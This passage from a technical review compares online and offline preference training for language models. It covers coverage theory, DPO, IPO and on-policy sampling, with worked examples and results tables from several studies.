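However, the proof shows only that a bad policy can fit the data, not that training would produce it. The penalty is also infinite only because a probability was set to exactly zero, which language models don't normally do. If the reference policy gave the third response a probability of 10^−12, the KL divergence in the β = 1 column would be about 2.3. The practical damage would depend mostly on how bad the third response was, which the stored comparisons don't record.

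### Why samples from the current policy prevent this

The KL divergence in the RLHF penalty is called the reverse KL. It averages over the current policy's responses, so estimating it directly requires sampling from that policy. The forward KL averages over the reference policy's responses instead, so stored samples are enough.

Suppose the β = 1 policy in the table appears during online training, and the reference probability of the third response is 10^−12. About one sample in ten is the third response, and its log-ratio is about 25, compared with −0.1 for A and B. The penalty therefore sharply lowers its probability unless the reward model gives it a very high score. DPO applies its version of the penalty only to stored responses, which do not include the third. Song and colleagues show that even DPO's forward KL can become arbitrarily large in the worst case.

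The separation also depends on the reward model's scores having a limit. If a reward model could give the third response an infinite score, online training would fail in the same example. With scores between −R′ and R′, the ideal RLHF policy has a KL divergence of at most 2R′/β from the reference, or 20 when R′ is 1 and β is 0.1. The assumption is realistic for RLHF because developers often clip or normalize rewards. DPO's implicit reward has no such limit, because the ratio inside its logarithm can grow indefinitely.

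Even when the reward is limited, the reward model can overrate a rare response within the allowed region. Online training will then make that response more likely, and labelling more samples with the same model won't correct the mistake. The penalty also doesn't explain all of online training's advantage. HyPO, Song and colleagues' variant of DPO, adds a reverse KL penalty on new unlabelled samples. It did better than DPO but worse than full online reinforcement learning. Song and colleagues suggest that a separate reward model may generalize better than DPO's implicit one.

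### Offline methods that need less coverage

Some offline methods do not need global coverage. One approach is *pessimism*, which scores a policy by a cautious estimate of its reward, so that training avoids responses the data barely cover. The data then need to cover only the best policy, a condition called single-policy coverage. The cautious estimate is hard to compute. Song and colleagues consider one such algorithm intractable for language models, and *Pointwise or Pairwise* (2026) points out that a developer using pessimism may need to know in advance how badly the best available reward model could fit the true reward. *Align Generative Artificial Intelligence with Human Preferences* (2026), which concerns replies to online reviews, proves a guarantee under single-policy coverage for its own offline method and contrasts it with DPO's dependence on covering all policies.

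Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF*, show that pessimism may be unnecessary. If every reward lies between 0 and 1, the exact solution of the RLHF objective can't raise or lower any response's probability by more than a factor of e^(1/β). They use this bound to prove that a policy trained on the plain reward estimate needs only single-policy coverage, even offline. The weakness that Song and colleagues identify therefore comes from DPO and similar losses, which don't limit the implicit reward, rather than from stored data itself.

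Stored data from the reference policy are likely to be enough when the same factor is small. It is 2.7 when β is 1, so the reference policy covers the best policy well, but it is 22,000 when β is 0.1. Developers who want only a small change in behaviour therefore have less reason to collect new samples than those who want a large one.

### What comparisons teach about unseen responses

Language models generalize, so a comparison of two polite answers may teach a model something about politeness in other responses. The discussion so far has left this out by treating each response as a separate item, so that labels on A and B give no information about a third response. When models generalize, coverage depends on whether the data include the relevant *features*, even if they don't include the best response.

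In an invented example with two features, response A has features (1, 0), B has (½, ½) and a third response has (0, 1). The reward is the first feature plus 10 times the second, so the three rewards are 1, 5.5 and 10. Comparisons of A and B alone can reveal that B's reward is 4.5 higher. B has half a unit less of the first feature than A and half a unit more of the second, so a unit of the second must be worth 9 more than a unit of the first. The third response differs from B in the same way, so it must beat B by another 4.5, even though no labelled comparison included it.

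Song and colleagues tested this with 100 artificial responses, each described by 16 features. They generated 10,000 comparisons among the first 50 responses, none of which included the best response. Both DPO and online reinforcement learning raised the probability of the unseen best response while lowering the average log-probability of the preferred responses in the data. A fall in the probability of preferred responses can therefore be a sign of successful generalization.

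In a second test, they treated 500 responses as unrelated items and trained with DPO on comparisons of only half of them. DPO raised the average probability of the other half, even though it had no information about their rewards. A developer who sees both stored responses become less likely can't tell from that alone which of these two things is happening.

### How on-policy batches improve their own coverage

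In *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*, Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026) study how coverage changes when new samples also receive new labels. They analyse DPO run in rounds, where each new policy is fitted only to the latest batch of pairs.

Their policies have the form

π_θ(y) = π₀(y) × exp(θ · φ(y)) / Z

where φ(y) is a fixed list of d features, θ is a list of weights that training adjusts, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. The target policy has weights θ*, and learning means reducing the distance r between θ and θ*.

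They also define coverage through features. A comparison reveals only differences between responses, so if a feature has the same value in every sampled response, the labels can't show how much it matters. Their coefficient C is the smallest number such that the variance of any weighted combination of features under the target policy is at most C times its variance under the source of the data. C is never larger than the largest probability ratio and may be much smaller. It is also at most e^(2r), so it approaches 1 as the policy approaches the target.

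Squared error after a round is roughly proportional to C divided by the batch size. A better policy has a smaller C, so the next batch of the same size produces a smaller error. Kim and colleagues call this feedback loop the *coverage improvement principle*.

An example with invented numbers shows how quickly it can work. The example assumes the worst case, C = e^(2r), a starting distance of 2, and a batch size that makes the squared distance after each round equal to 0.01 × C.

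| Round | Distance before | C | Distance after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.00 | 54.6 | 0.74 |
| 2 | 0.74 | 4.4 | 0.21 |
| 3 | 0.21 | 1.5 | 0.12 |
| 4 | 0.12 | 1.3 | 0.11 |

Coverage is nearly perfect by the third round. After that, the random noise in a batch of that size prevents further progress. For an offline learner, C would stay at 54.6. It would need about 36 batches of comparisons from the starting policy to reach the same distance as three on-policy batches.

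The loop starts only if the first batch is large enough. With batches a twentieth of the size, the formula gives a distance of 3.3 after the first round, which is larger than the starting distance of 2, so it no longer guarantees improvement. Kim and colleagues show that the minimum batch size grows in proportion to the starting value of C. Poor initial coverage therefore still requires larger batches, even when they are sampled from the current policy.

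The best batch size also changes during training. Under a somewhat stronger assumption about how fast coverage improves, Kim and colleagues show that a developer can start with a large batch, use progressively smaller ones, and finish with one large enough for the desired precision. The first batch must be large to overcome poor coverage, and the last must be large enough to average out noise in the labels. Kim and colleagues also design a sampler that needs only two rounds because it mixes the policy's own responses with specially chosen ones.

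### How many comparisons this can save

Kim and colleagues also prove a lower bound for offline learning. For the worst-case starting policy and target, any method that learns only from the starting policy's pairs needs at least of the order of C/ε² comparisons to reduce the distance to ε. A better loss function can't avoid this limit, because it comes from the information in the data. If the pairs came from another model, that model's coverage of the target replaces C.

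On-policy DPO needs comparisons of the order of the larger of two quantities:

C × ln(R/ε) and R²/ε²

Here R is the largest distance from the target at which training may start. The first quantity is the amount of data needed to overcome poor coverage, and the second is the amount normally needed to learn precisely from noisy labels. Offline learning needs the product of the two amounts, while on-policy learning needs only about the larger one.

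With C at 100 and ε at 0.01, the offline requirement is 1,000,000 comparisons. A simplified on-policy formula, C ln(1/ε), gives 460, but it omits the extra comparisons needed because labels are noisy. Because C is at most e^(2R), R must be at least 2.3 when C is 100, which makes the label-noise term, R²/ε², at least 53,000. The saving is then about 19-fold instead of 2,000-fold. The following table uses the smallest possible R in each case and omits all other constants.

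| C | Target distance ε | Offline comparisons | On-policy comparisons | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 | 10,000 | 530 | 19 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 1,000,000 | 53,000 | 19 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.1 | 100 million | 4.2 million | 24 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.01 | 10 billion | 6.5 million | 1,500 |

The saving is very large only when coverage is poor and the developer wants high precision. Poor coverage alone isn't enough, because the on-policy learner also has to collect a first batch whose size is proportional to C.

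Similar results exist for imitation learning, in which a model learns from an expert's outputs instead of from comparisons. *When Does Online Imitation Learning Help in LLM Post-Training?* (2026) proves that offline imitation unavoidably does worse when the expert's data has poor coverage, while the guarantee for online imitation depends on the base policy's coverage, which is typically better.

The benefit of online data also depends on how error is measured. Kim and colleagues define the error ε as a distance between weights. The KL divergence between the learned and target policies is at most the square of that distance, so a distance of 0.01 means a divergence of at most 0.0001. Wu and colleagues instead define ε as the shortfall on the RLHF objective, and find that offline learning needs on the order of 1/ε comparisons. This agrees with Kim and colleagues' 1/ε² because the shortfall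 is proportional to the KL divergence.

Kang (2026), in *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods*, uses a looser measure based only on whether the learned reward ranks the right response first. By this measure, offline data from the reference policy need only on the order of ln(1/ε) comparisons, because the ranking can become correct long before the policy's exact probabilities do. The measure is reasonable for a reward model that picks one answer from several candidates, but less informative about a policy that samples its own answers.

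Kang also assumes that the best response to each prompt beats every other by a fixed margin. This seems doubtful for open-ended writing, where moving a comma or swapping in a synonym often produces an equally good answer. The hidden constant matters too, since it takes many comparisons to tell possible rewards apart if the reference policy seldom writes the responses on which they differ.

### How far the assumptions hold for language models

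Linear softmax policies have fixed features, so training changes only their weights, but fine-tuning a neural network usually changes the features too. Assuming fixed features may be a fair approximation for small updates, but it is least convincing for the large changes in behaviour where coverage matters most. Kim and colleagues also assume that some choice of weights gives exactly the target policy. If none does, some error will remain however much data is collected.

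Their labeller follows the Bradley-Terry model exactly, so it makes no systematic errors and has no circular preferences. If an AI judge favours long answers, on-policy DPO will converge on the judge's preferences instead of the ones the developer intended.

The minimum batch size is the hardest condition to check. The average probability ratio in Anthropic's early RLHF runs was more than e^25, or about 70 billion, which would be an impractical number of pairs for a batch. Coverage measured through features could be far better than that, but Kim and colleagues report win rates and reward scores, not C. The other constants in the theorem are large too. With 1,000 features, Euclidean distance and β = 1/R, the theorem requires more than 2.8 billion pairs per batch even if coverage is perfect. Real training works with far fewer, so the theorem is better evidence for the feedback loop than for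 any particular number of labels.

The experiments fit the theory but don't isolate the effect of coverage. Kim and colleagues trained a model with 1.4 billion parameters to summarize online posts, and used a larger reward model to label response pairs. On-policy DPO kept improving over five rounds, while offline DPO, trained for five passes over the first round's data, levelled off early and then got worse. But the on-policy run used new responses and labels in every round, so it trained on about five times as many labelled pairs. Some of its advantage may have come from the extra data instead of better coverage.

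They also trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model for general conversation. Its length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark in which an AI judge compares responses with those of GPT-4 Turbo, started at 32.0%. It rose to 39.8%, 43.2% and 45.4% over three on-policy rounds, while three passes of offline DPO raised it to 41.3%. On-policy training overtook the finished offline run only in the second round, when the updated policy had begun to supply the data.

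## What controlled comparisons of online and offline training found

Kim and colleagues' on-policy runs received new labels as well as new responses, so either could explain why they outperformed offline training. A cleaner comparison starts both runs from the same labels and changes only the source of the responses. Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) made such a comparison at Google DeepMind in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, then tested five explanations for the result.

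### One loss, two sources of responses

Tang and colleagues used IPO (identity preference optimization), a close relative of DPO. For a pair in which A beat B, let g be the gap between the log-ratios that also appears in the DPO loss:

g = log(π(A)/π₀(A)) − log(π(B)/π₀(B))

The IPO loss is then (β × g − ½)². The DPO loss keeps falling as the gap g grows, but the IPO loss is lowest when g is 1/(2β). With β at 0.1, the usual setting in these experiments, the target gap is 5, so the winner's ratio should be about 148 times the loser's. The formula works for pairs from any source, so the same training code can run online or offline.

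The experiments used public comparisons for four tasks: OpenAI's summaries of online posts, Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, and votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two chatbots. Tang and colleagues first trained an 11-billion-parameter *preference model* on the human labels. A preference model takes both responses as input and outputs the probability that one is better, whereas a reward model scores each response alone. They called it the golden model, used it to relabel every stored pair, and treated its labels as the truth. This let them measure quality without hiring human raters.

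The offline runs trained a policy with 770 million parameters directly on the relabelled pairs. The online runs used the same pairs to train a second preference model of that size, which then labelled new pairs sampled from the current policy. All runs used the same prompts and started from the same model, fine-tuned to imitate the stored responses.

Offline runs learned from better labels, the golden model's own judgements, while online runs learned from a smaller model's imitation of them. This should favour offline training, so it makes an online lead more convincing. However, the online runs also saw more distinct responses (128,000 new pairs, from 4,000 steps of 32 pairs each) and needed extra computation to generate and label them.

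### Win rate against KL divergence

A policy trained on imperfect labels usually improves at first and then gets worse, even as its score on the learned reward keeps rising. This decline, called *over-optimization*, happens because the policy increasingly exploits the reward's errors. Comparing two runs after the same number of steps can therefore be misleading, since one policy may have moved much further from its starting point.

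Tang and colleagues plotted the win rate of each saved version of a policy against its KL divergence from the starting policy. The win rate was the share of 2,048 prompts on which the golden model preferred the policy's response to that of a fixed baseline. The baseline was a strong policy trained online with the golden model as its labeller.

On all four tasks, the win rate rose and then fell as KL divergence increased, for both online and offline training. At the same KL divergence, the online policies generally won more often, and their best win rate was higher on every task. The difference was larger for summarization and helpfulness than for the other two tasks. Poor tuning of the offline runs is unlikely to explain the online policies' advantage, because Tang and colleagues varied the learning rate, β and length of training for the offline runs but used one setting for the online runs.

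Online training still over-optimized. The small preference model became less accurate on new pairs as the policy moved away from the preference model's training data. An online run that goes on too long can therefore end up worse than an offline run stopped at its peak. The plots also don't show how much computation each run used, since a policy can use a lot of computation without moving far from where it began.

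### The fate of five explanations

| Possible explanation | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Online data are more varied | Train offline on the pairs from an online run, in random order | Little better than the stored pairs, except on Chatbot Arena |
| The stored responses are too poor | Train offline on pairs from a finished online policy | Only slightly better than the starting policy |
| Offline policies are worse at ranking pairs | Compare ranking accuracy with win rate | Little positive relationship |
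| The loss compares responses instead of imitating good ones | Train only on the winner of each pair | The gap remained, except on Chatbot Arena |
| The policies are too small | Repeat with up to 11 billion parameters | The gap narrowed slowly |

For the random-order test, Tang and colleagues saved every pair and label from an online run. Training on them in their original order reproduced the run, although omitting even one or two batches made the learning curves diverge. Training on the same data in random order mostly failed to match online training, even though the data included pairs from the much better policy at the end of the run. A small amount of shuffling did no harm, which is encouraging for training in rounds, where the pairs are always slightly out of date.

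This result is compatible with the coverage theorems, even though the ordered and shuffled datasets have identical coverage. The theorems describe what a learner could get from a dataset by fitting it well, while this experiment also depends on the path that training takes, so good coverage may be necessary but not sufficient. In random order, the policy trains early on responses that it would almost never write at that stage, and later on responses that it has stopped writing.

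To test the effect of response quality, Tang and colleagues sampled both responses in each pair from a finished online policy, had the golden model label them, and trained a new policy offline for 20,000 steps. In theory, the new policy should have outperformed the one that supplied the data, but it performed far worse. They suggest that the theory fails because it assumes the data source could produce any response, when in practice it produces only a narrow range. For example, if a finished policy always writes accurate summaries, its pairs contain no evidence that the starting policy's inaccurate ones are bad.

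They then varied the source of each response separately. Pairing the starting policy's responses with responses from step 800 of online training worked much better than pairing responses from steps 800 and 4,000. At least one response had to come from the starting policy; a large difference in quality was not enough. The original stored pairs were also hard to beat, probably because the starting policy had learned to write similar responses. An offline dataset can therefore provide some of the benefit of online training if it includes the model's own responses.

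The order of the data mattered less when training only imitated the winner of each pair, and shuffled online data then worked about as well as online training. One plausible reason is that imitation always raises the probability of a known good response, whereas lowering the probability of a response the policy no longer writes doesn't determine which responses should become more likely.

On two of the three tasks in the size comparison, policies trained on shuffled data came closer to the online result as they grew larger, while policies trained on the stored pairs caught up much more slowly. All the policies were T5 models generating at most 128 tokens, so the gaps may differ in size for current systems.

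### Better at ranking pairs, worse at writing responses

A policy that writes responses can also be used to rank them. The preferred response in a pair is the one whose probability has risen by the larger factor since the start of training. The offline policies ranked 60–70% of the stored pairs correctly and the online policies slightly fewer than half, but the online policies wrote better responses.

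To see how this can happen, suppose that response C is excellent, A is good, B is poor and D is terrible, and that the stored data contain only comparisons of A and B.

| Response | Reference policy | Offline policy | Online policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (good) | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| B (poor) | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.12 |
| C (excellent) | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.80 |
| D (terrible) | 0.30 | 0.65 | 0.03 |

The offline policy multiplied A's probability by 0.75 and B's by 0.25, so it ranks the pair correctly, but it generates the terrible response 65% of the time. The online policy multiplied A's probability by 0.25 and B's by 0.30, so it ranks the pair incorrectly, but this hardly matters because it generates the excellent response 80% of the time.

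Real training shows part of this pattern. In all of Tang and colleagues' runs, the winning responses in the stored data became less likely, and their probability fell most steeply in the offline runs. Those runs often ranked pairs correctly by making the winner less likely and the loser even less likely. Online training keeps changing the pairs, so the policy has little time to learn to rank any one set, but the training repeatedly moves probability away from the worse of the responses the policy currently writes.

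None of the policies could rank pairs of their own responses significantly better than chance. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a perfectly trained policy would rank every pair correctly, so even the online policies were probably far from optimal.

### When good responses are rare

Online training doesn't help equally on every task. Tajwar and colleagues separated two features that training methods often combine: sampling from the current policy, and lowering the probability of bad responses instead of only raising that of good ones. PPO has both features, DPO on stored pairs has only the second, and repeated supervised training on a policy's own best samples has only the first.

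Reinforcement learning makes some responses less likely because it compares each reward with the average. If two samples score 0.9 and 0.3, their average is 0.6, so training makes the first more likely and the second less likely, even though both scores are positive.

Tajwar and colleagues studied simple artificial problems, synthetic language tasks and larger tasks built from the AlpacaFarm and UltraFeedback datasets. They found that each feature generally improved results and that the two were complementary. New samples helped most when the best responses were unlikely under the reference policy. If the reference policy already produced good responses often, offline supervised training could be enough.

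Simple arithmetic shows why rarity matters. Suppose the reference policy writes the best response 1% of the time, and training imitates the winner of each sampled pair. The best response appears in a pair with probability 1 − 0.99², so it makes up about 2% of the winners. A policy that imitates these winners perfectly will also write it about 2% of the time, however many stored pairs there are. If the new policy then samples new pairs and the process repeats, the share nearly doubles in each early round and reaches 72% after seven rounds. A response that starts at 60% reaches 84% after one round, so new samples can add much less.

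Making the rejected responses less likely can shift more probability using the same preference pairs. Tajwar and colleagues describe supervised training as *mode-covering* because it trains the model to give probability to all the good responses in the data. They describe reinforcement learning and some losses that compare pairs as *mode-seeking* because these can quickly concentrate probability on a few high-reward responses. This helps when one good answer is enough, but it may reduce variety.

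Developers also have to choose between generating more responses and training longer on those they have. Tajwar and colleagues found that each can partly substitute for the other, so the best balance depends on how much compute generation takes relative to training.

### How can old labels teach more through new samples?

In most of these experiments, the online runs used no more human judgements than the offline ones, so their lead is puzzling. In *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) frame the puzzle using the data processing inequality, a result in information theory. It implies that passing data through a reward model can lose information about human preferences but can't add any.

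They also prove that online and offline training should sometimes give exactly the same policy. If we leave out the reference policy for simplicity, any policy π defines a reward for each response, r(y) = log π(y), and offline training finds the policy whose rewards best explain the recorded choices. Online training first finds the reward model that best explains those choices, then finds the policy with the highest average reward plus entropy, a measure of how varied the policy's responses are. That policy gives each response a probability proportional to exp(r(y)).

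If reward models and policies can express the same set of rewards, both procedures choose the same rewards. Suppose offline training gives three responses probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Their rewards are −0.51, −1.20 and −2.30, and exponentiating these gives back the original probabilities, so using a reward model changes nothing. With a reference policy, the result also requires that the model can represent the ideal policy exactly.

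Swamy and colleagues' theorem holds regardless of data coverage, but it doesn't contradict Song and colleagues' result that online training needs less coverage. That result relies on a limit that applies only to the reward model's scores, whereas the theorem assumes both methods are equally constrained.

### The gap appears anyway

The theorem assumes perfect training, so Swamy and colleagues tested what happens in practice. They trained Pythia models with 1.4 and 2.8 billion parameters to summarize online posts. The reward model and the offline DPO policy started from the same model and were trained on the same 92,900 human comparisons. For online DPO, the policy generated 25 summaries of each post, the reward model ranked them, and the highest-ranked and lowest-ranked summaries became a new training pair.

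*All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, in a version submitted to a 2026 conference, gives the following win rates against summaries written by people, with GPT-4o as the judge:

| Training | 1.4 billion parameters | 2.8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 26.2% | 30.5% |
| Offline DPO | 49.7% | 54.9% |
| Offline DPO, two passes | 52.2% | – |
| Online DPO from the fine-tuned model | 56.1% | 60.8% |
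| Offline DPO, then online DPO | 59.3% | 59.4% |

Offline DPO and online DPO from the fine-tuned model used the same number of training steps, so longer training can't explain their difference of about six points. The same applies to the 1.4-billion-parameter runs with two passes, where the gap was seven points. Each figure is an average over three training runs. With 600 test prompts, a win rate near 50% has a standard error of about two points in a single run, so the small drop in the last row for the larger model may be due to chance.

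These experiments were "online" only in a weak sense. To save computation, the policy wrote all its summaries once, before the training stage that used them. The data were on-policy only at the first step, so the benefit can't have come from constantly refreshing them. The quality gap within pairs also differed, because each online pair consisted of the best and worst of 25 summaries. Producing 92,900 pairs this way required generating about 2.3 million summaries, and counting training steps leaves out that computation.

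### Judging may be easier to learn than writing

Swamy and colleagues explain the gap with an idea similar to Xiong and colleagues' conjecture that judging a response is simpler than producing one. They call this difference a *generation-verification gap*. A reward model judges a finished response, while a policy has to choose each token by considering everything that might follow. Neural networks often learn simple functions from fewer examples than complicated ones, even when they are large enough to represent both. A limited set of comparisons may therefore be enough to train a fairly good reward model but not a good policy.

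Once a reward model has been trained, reinforcement learning can use it to train a policy without more human labels. This narrows the search to policies that are optimal under a simple reward model. Offline training searches among all policies, including many that fit the comparisons but don't correspond to any simple reward model. In this account, new samples are used to work out which policy the learned reward model favors.

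Some evidence supports the claim that judging summaries is simpler than writing them. When a 6.9-billion-parameter policy wrote several summaries and a reward model picked the best, a much smaller reward model did almost as well as one the same size as the policy. A reward model larger than the policy was not clearly better.

The explanation also predicts that online training should stop helping when judging a response is as hard as writing one. One of the two tests of this prediction in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* limited summaries to two words, which require little planning. Offline DPO reached a win rate of 21.9%, and adding online DPO raised it to only 23.2%.

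The other test replaced human preferences with ROUGE-L, which measures how many words of a reference summary appear in the same order in the new one. The reward model was not given the reference, so judging summaries accurately would have required predicting the reference, and a model that could do that could also write it. Offline DPO scored 0.354, adding online DPO gave 0.352, and a second offline pass gave 0.358.

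These results fit the prediction but don't rule out simpler explanations. The policy sampled its summaries with very little randomness, so 25 two-word summaries of a post may have been nearly identical, leaving little to compare. In the ROUGE-L test, the offline pairs were already the best and worst of 25 samples from the starting policy. Online DPO therefore had less room to improve on offline DPO than in the main experiment, where the offline pairs came from a mixture of other models.

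### Rival explanations

Swamy and colleagues also tried to rule out other explanations:

- **Better control of drift:** Song and colleagues trace the gap partly to offline DPO's weak control of the KL divergence. The summarization runs used the same form of penalty online and offline, and a gap remained, as it did with Song and colleagues' own HyPO.
- **Easier training:** Redundant examples can sometimes make a solution easier to find. But when Swamy and colleagues nearly tripled the number of prompts used for online DPO, the win rates rose by only about half a point.
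- **More varied data for the reward model:** Reward models might make better use of comparisons from many sources. Swamy and colleagues replaced the human-labelled pairs with pairs from the fine-tuned model, labelled by GPT-4o. Offline DPO reached 56.8%, and continuing with online DPO raised this to 65.2%.
- **Better generalization:** Reward models predicted held-out human choices better than policies did, and were also better at picking summaries from new samples. Swamy and colleagues accept this as part of what happens, but argue that it still needs an explanation, which a simpler judging task could supply.

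In the GPT-4o experiment, online DPO from the fine-tuned model reached 58.8%, only two points above offline DPO. Both used responses from that model, so the offline pairs were on-policy at the start of training, and most of the usual gap disappeared. The labeller had also changed, and GPT-4o also judged the final summaries, so the source of the responses may not fully explain the smaller gap.

An easier judging task can't explain everything Tang and colleagues observed. Their shuffled dataset had the same labels from the same preference model as the online run. It worked as well as the online run when training only imitated winners, but mostly not with IPO. Refreshing the samples throughout training also can't explain Swamy and colleagues' results. The two sets of experiments are compatible if a learned judge adds something that direct training on the comparisons misses and if current samples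 make it easier for a policy to learn from that judge.

### A multilingual test from 2026

Zhang, Basirat and Elliott (2026), in *CROCO*, tested how the source of responses affects training, using a more recent model, EuroLLM-9B, in seven European languages. The model wrote 64 responses to each prompt, and a reward model scored them. The highest-scoring response became the winner, and one scoring about two standard deviations below the average became the loser. The researchers trained EuroLLM-9B on these pairs, and in a separate run trained it on pairs built the same way from the responses of a smaller model, aya-3B.

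The researchers measured performance with EuroEval, a collection of tests of knowledge, reading and language use. Training on responses from aya-3B raised EuroLLM-9B's score by at most 1.7 points over the original model, and slightly lowered it in several languages. Training on EuroLLM-9B's own responses had raised it by up to 3.6 points. The researchers take this as confirmation that using on-policy data matters more than the quality of the model that wrote the responses.

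The evidence is weaker than this suggests. The 3.6-point gain came from training on Italian alone. When they trained on all seven languages together, the gains were as follows:

| Language | Own responses | Responses from aya-3B |
|---|---|---|
| Danish | +1.1 | +1.7 |
| German | +1.2 | +0.5 |
| English | +0.3 | −0.4 |
| Spanish | +0.9 | +0.3 |
| French | +0.8 | +0.1 |
| Italian | −1.3 | −0.1 |
| Dutch | 0.0 | −0.7 |

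The simple averages are 0.4 and 0.2 points. The model's own responses did better in five languages, but aya-3B's did better in Danish and Italian. Aya-3B is smaller and sampled with much less randomness, so its pairs probably differed in quality and contrast as well as source.

Zhang, Basirat and Elliott also compared offline DPO with an online version on the Danish tests. The offline run gained about 0.6 points, while the online run stayed within 0.2 points of the original model. They suspect that repeated training against the same reward model amplified its biases. The online run generated only 16 responses per prompt instead of 64, and they call the result suggestive. The offline run used the model's own responses, so its gain still shows that on-policy responses can help without continual sampling.

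### Which comparisons isolate the source of responses

Few of these comparisons change only one thing. The table lists what differed between the two sides of each.

| Comparison | Source of responses | Labeller | Other differences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tang and colleagues, online and offline | Current policy or stored pairs | Small preference model or golden model | Number of distinct responses, computation |
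| Tang and colleagues, ordered and shuffled | Same | Same | Order of the pairs |
| Tang and colleagues, several offline datasets | Different policies | Same | Quality and contrast of the responses |
| Tajwar and colleagues, different training methods | Current policy or stored pairs | Reward model or original labels | Loss function in some cases |
| Swamy and colleagues, human comparisons | Starting policy or a mixture of other models | Reward model or people | Contrast, computation for generation |
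| Zhang, Basirat and Elliott, own and other responses | EuroLLM-9B or aya-3B | Same | Model size, randomness of sampling |

Tang and colleagues' offline datasets come closest to isolating the effect of the responses' source, since the golden model labelled all of them and every run used the same loss. Their shuffled dataset isolates the effect of the pairs' timing. Comparing Guo's online AI feedback with DPO on stored human labels changes both the labeller and the responses, so a higher win rate could come from the AI judge, the newer responses or both. Swamy and colleagues avoided adding a new source of judgement by using a reward model fitted to the original labels.

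## When data from other models work as well or better

Most of the controlled comparisons favoured on-policy data, though sometimes only by a small margin. Tajwar and colleagues found that stored responses can be enough if the starting policy already produces good ones often. *Is On-Policy Data Always the Best Choice* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2025) identified models that learn more from other models' responses than from their own.

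### Three models, two sources of responses

The experiments used three models. Meta had already trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct with RLHF, while Zephyr (7 billion parameters) and Phi-2 (2.7 billion) had only had supervised fine-tuning. Each model went through two rounds of DPO on the prompts from UltraFeedback. In an off-policy round, the pairs were UltraFeedback's stored responses, which came from many models. In an on-policy round, the current policy wrote two responses to each prompt. PairRM, a small preference model, labelled the pairs in both kinds of round.

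The table gives length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0.

| Training data | Llama-3 | Zephyr | Phi-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.6% | 8.1% | 5.8% |
| Off-policy | 27.7% | 20.8% | 6.0% |
| On-policy | 34.0% | 13.7% | 4.2% |
| Off-policy, then off-policy | 27.8% | 23.8% | 6.4% |
| Off-policy, then on-policy | 40.6% | 33.3% | 4.9% |
| On-policy, then off-policy | 36.4% | 22.2% | 5.7% |
| On-policy, then on-policy | 44.5% | 19.2% | 5.6% |

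In the first round, Llama-3 gained three times as much from its own responses as from the stored ones, while Zephyr gained less than half as much from its own as from the stored ones. But after an off-policy round, Zephyr gained 12.5 points from its own responses and 3.0 from more stored ones. Phi-2 got slightly worse when trained on its own responses. Its changes are hard to distinguish from chance, since a win rate near 5% on AlpacaEval's 805 prompts has a standard error of about 0.8 points. Still, the stored responses did better in all three of Phi-2's comparisons.

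Part of Zephyr's early gain may come from writing longer responses. Its responses were short at first, and their average length more than doubled after the off-policy round but grew by about half after the on-policy round. The win rates adjust for length, but a longer answer can also cover more of what the user asked for. A policy that writes only short answers can't produce a preference pair that includes such an answer.

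### The two-stage account

Sun and colleagues propose that preference training has two stages. In the *preference injection* stage, the policy rarely generates responses the labeller would rate highly, so it needs varied responses to learn what the labeller prefers. In the *preference fine-tuning* stage, it already generates some good responses and benefits more from high-quality data.

To test this separately from the on-policy question, they also trained Zephyr on pairs written by Llama-3-8B-Instruct. GPT-4 Turbo preferred Llama-3's responses to UltraFeedback's winners 59% of the time, after adjusting for length. But Llama-3's pairs were less varied, meaning that the model being trained assigned more similar probabilities to the two responses in a pair.

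| Source of the responses | Zephyr's gain in round 1 | Gain after an off-policy round |
|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback's mixture of models | 12.7 points | 3.0 points |
| Llama-3 | 5.4 points | 8.6 points |
| Zephyr itself | 5.6 points | 12.5 points |

The first column supports the claim about variety, since better responses from a single model helped no more than Zephyr's own. The second column only partly supports the claim about quality. Llama-3's responses worked better than UltraFeedback's, but Zephyr's own worked better still, even though Zephyr's win rate at that point (20.8%) was below Llama-3's (24.6%). Quality therefore doesn't seem to explain all of the advantage of on-policy data.

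### Does the account predict anything?

The two-stage account is circular on its own, because it defines the injection stage as the one in which off-policy data work better. Sun and colleagues make it testable by taking a measurement before training. For each prompt, PairRM compares each of two responses from the policy with each of two from the stored data. If the policy's responses win more than half of all these comparisons, the developer should train on them, and otherwise on the stored data. Testing 2,000 prompts takes about 3% of the computation of one pass through the training data.

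The test compares how close the current policy and the source of the stored data are to an ideal policy, whose probabilities rank responses exactly as the labeller would. If each assigns higher probability to its own responses than to the other's, the one whose responses the labeller prefers more often is closer to that ideal.

Llama-3 won 62% of comparisons at the start, Zephyr 40% and Phi-2 23%. After an off-policy round, Zephyr won 66%, so the test correctly favored switching to its own responses. The test was right for eight of the nine policies that started a round. The exception was Zephyr after an on-policy round. It won 58% of comparisons, but then gained 8.5 points from stored responses and 5.5 from its own.

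Sun and colleagues attribute this miss to the low quality of Zephyr's responses, which GPT-4 Turbo preferred to the stored ones only 46% of the time. But the test already compared quality, so this explanation means only that PairRM and GPT-4 Turbo disagreed.

Experiments with Qwen2.5-1.5B and Pythia-6.9B added six correct recommendations, bringing the total to 14 out of 15. The test therefore predicts well, but a cruder rule fits all 15 cases. The policy's own responses were the better choice when its AlpacaEval win rate was above 20%, and the stored responses were better when it was below 14%. Such a rule is easy to find in hindsight and would not carry over to a different corpus, but it suggests that the test mostly measures how good the policy is compared with the stored data.

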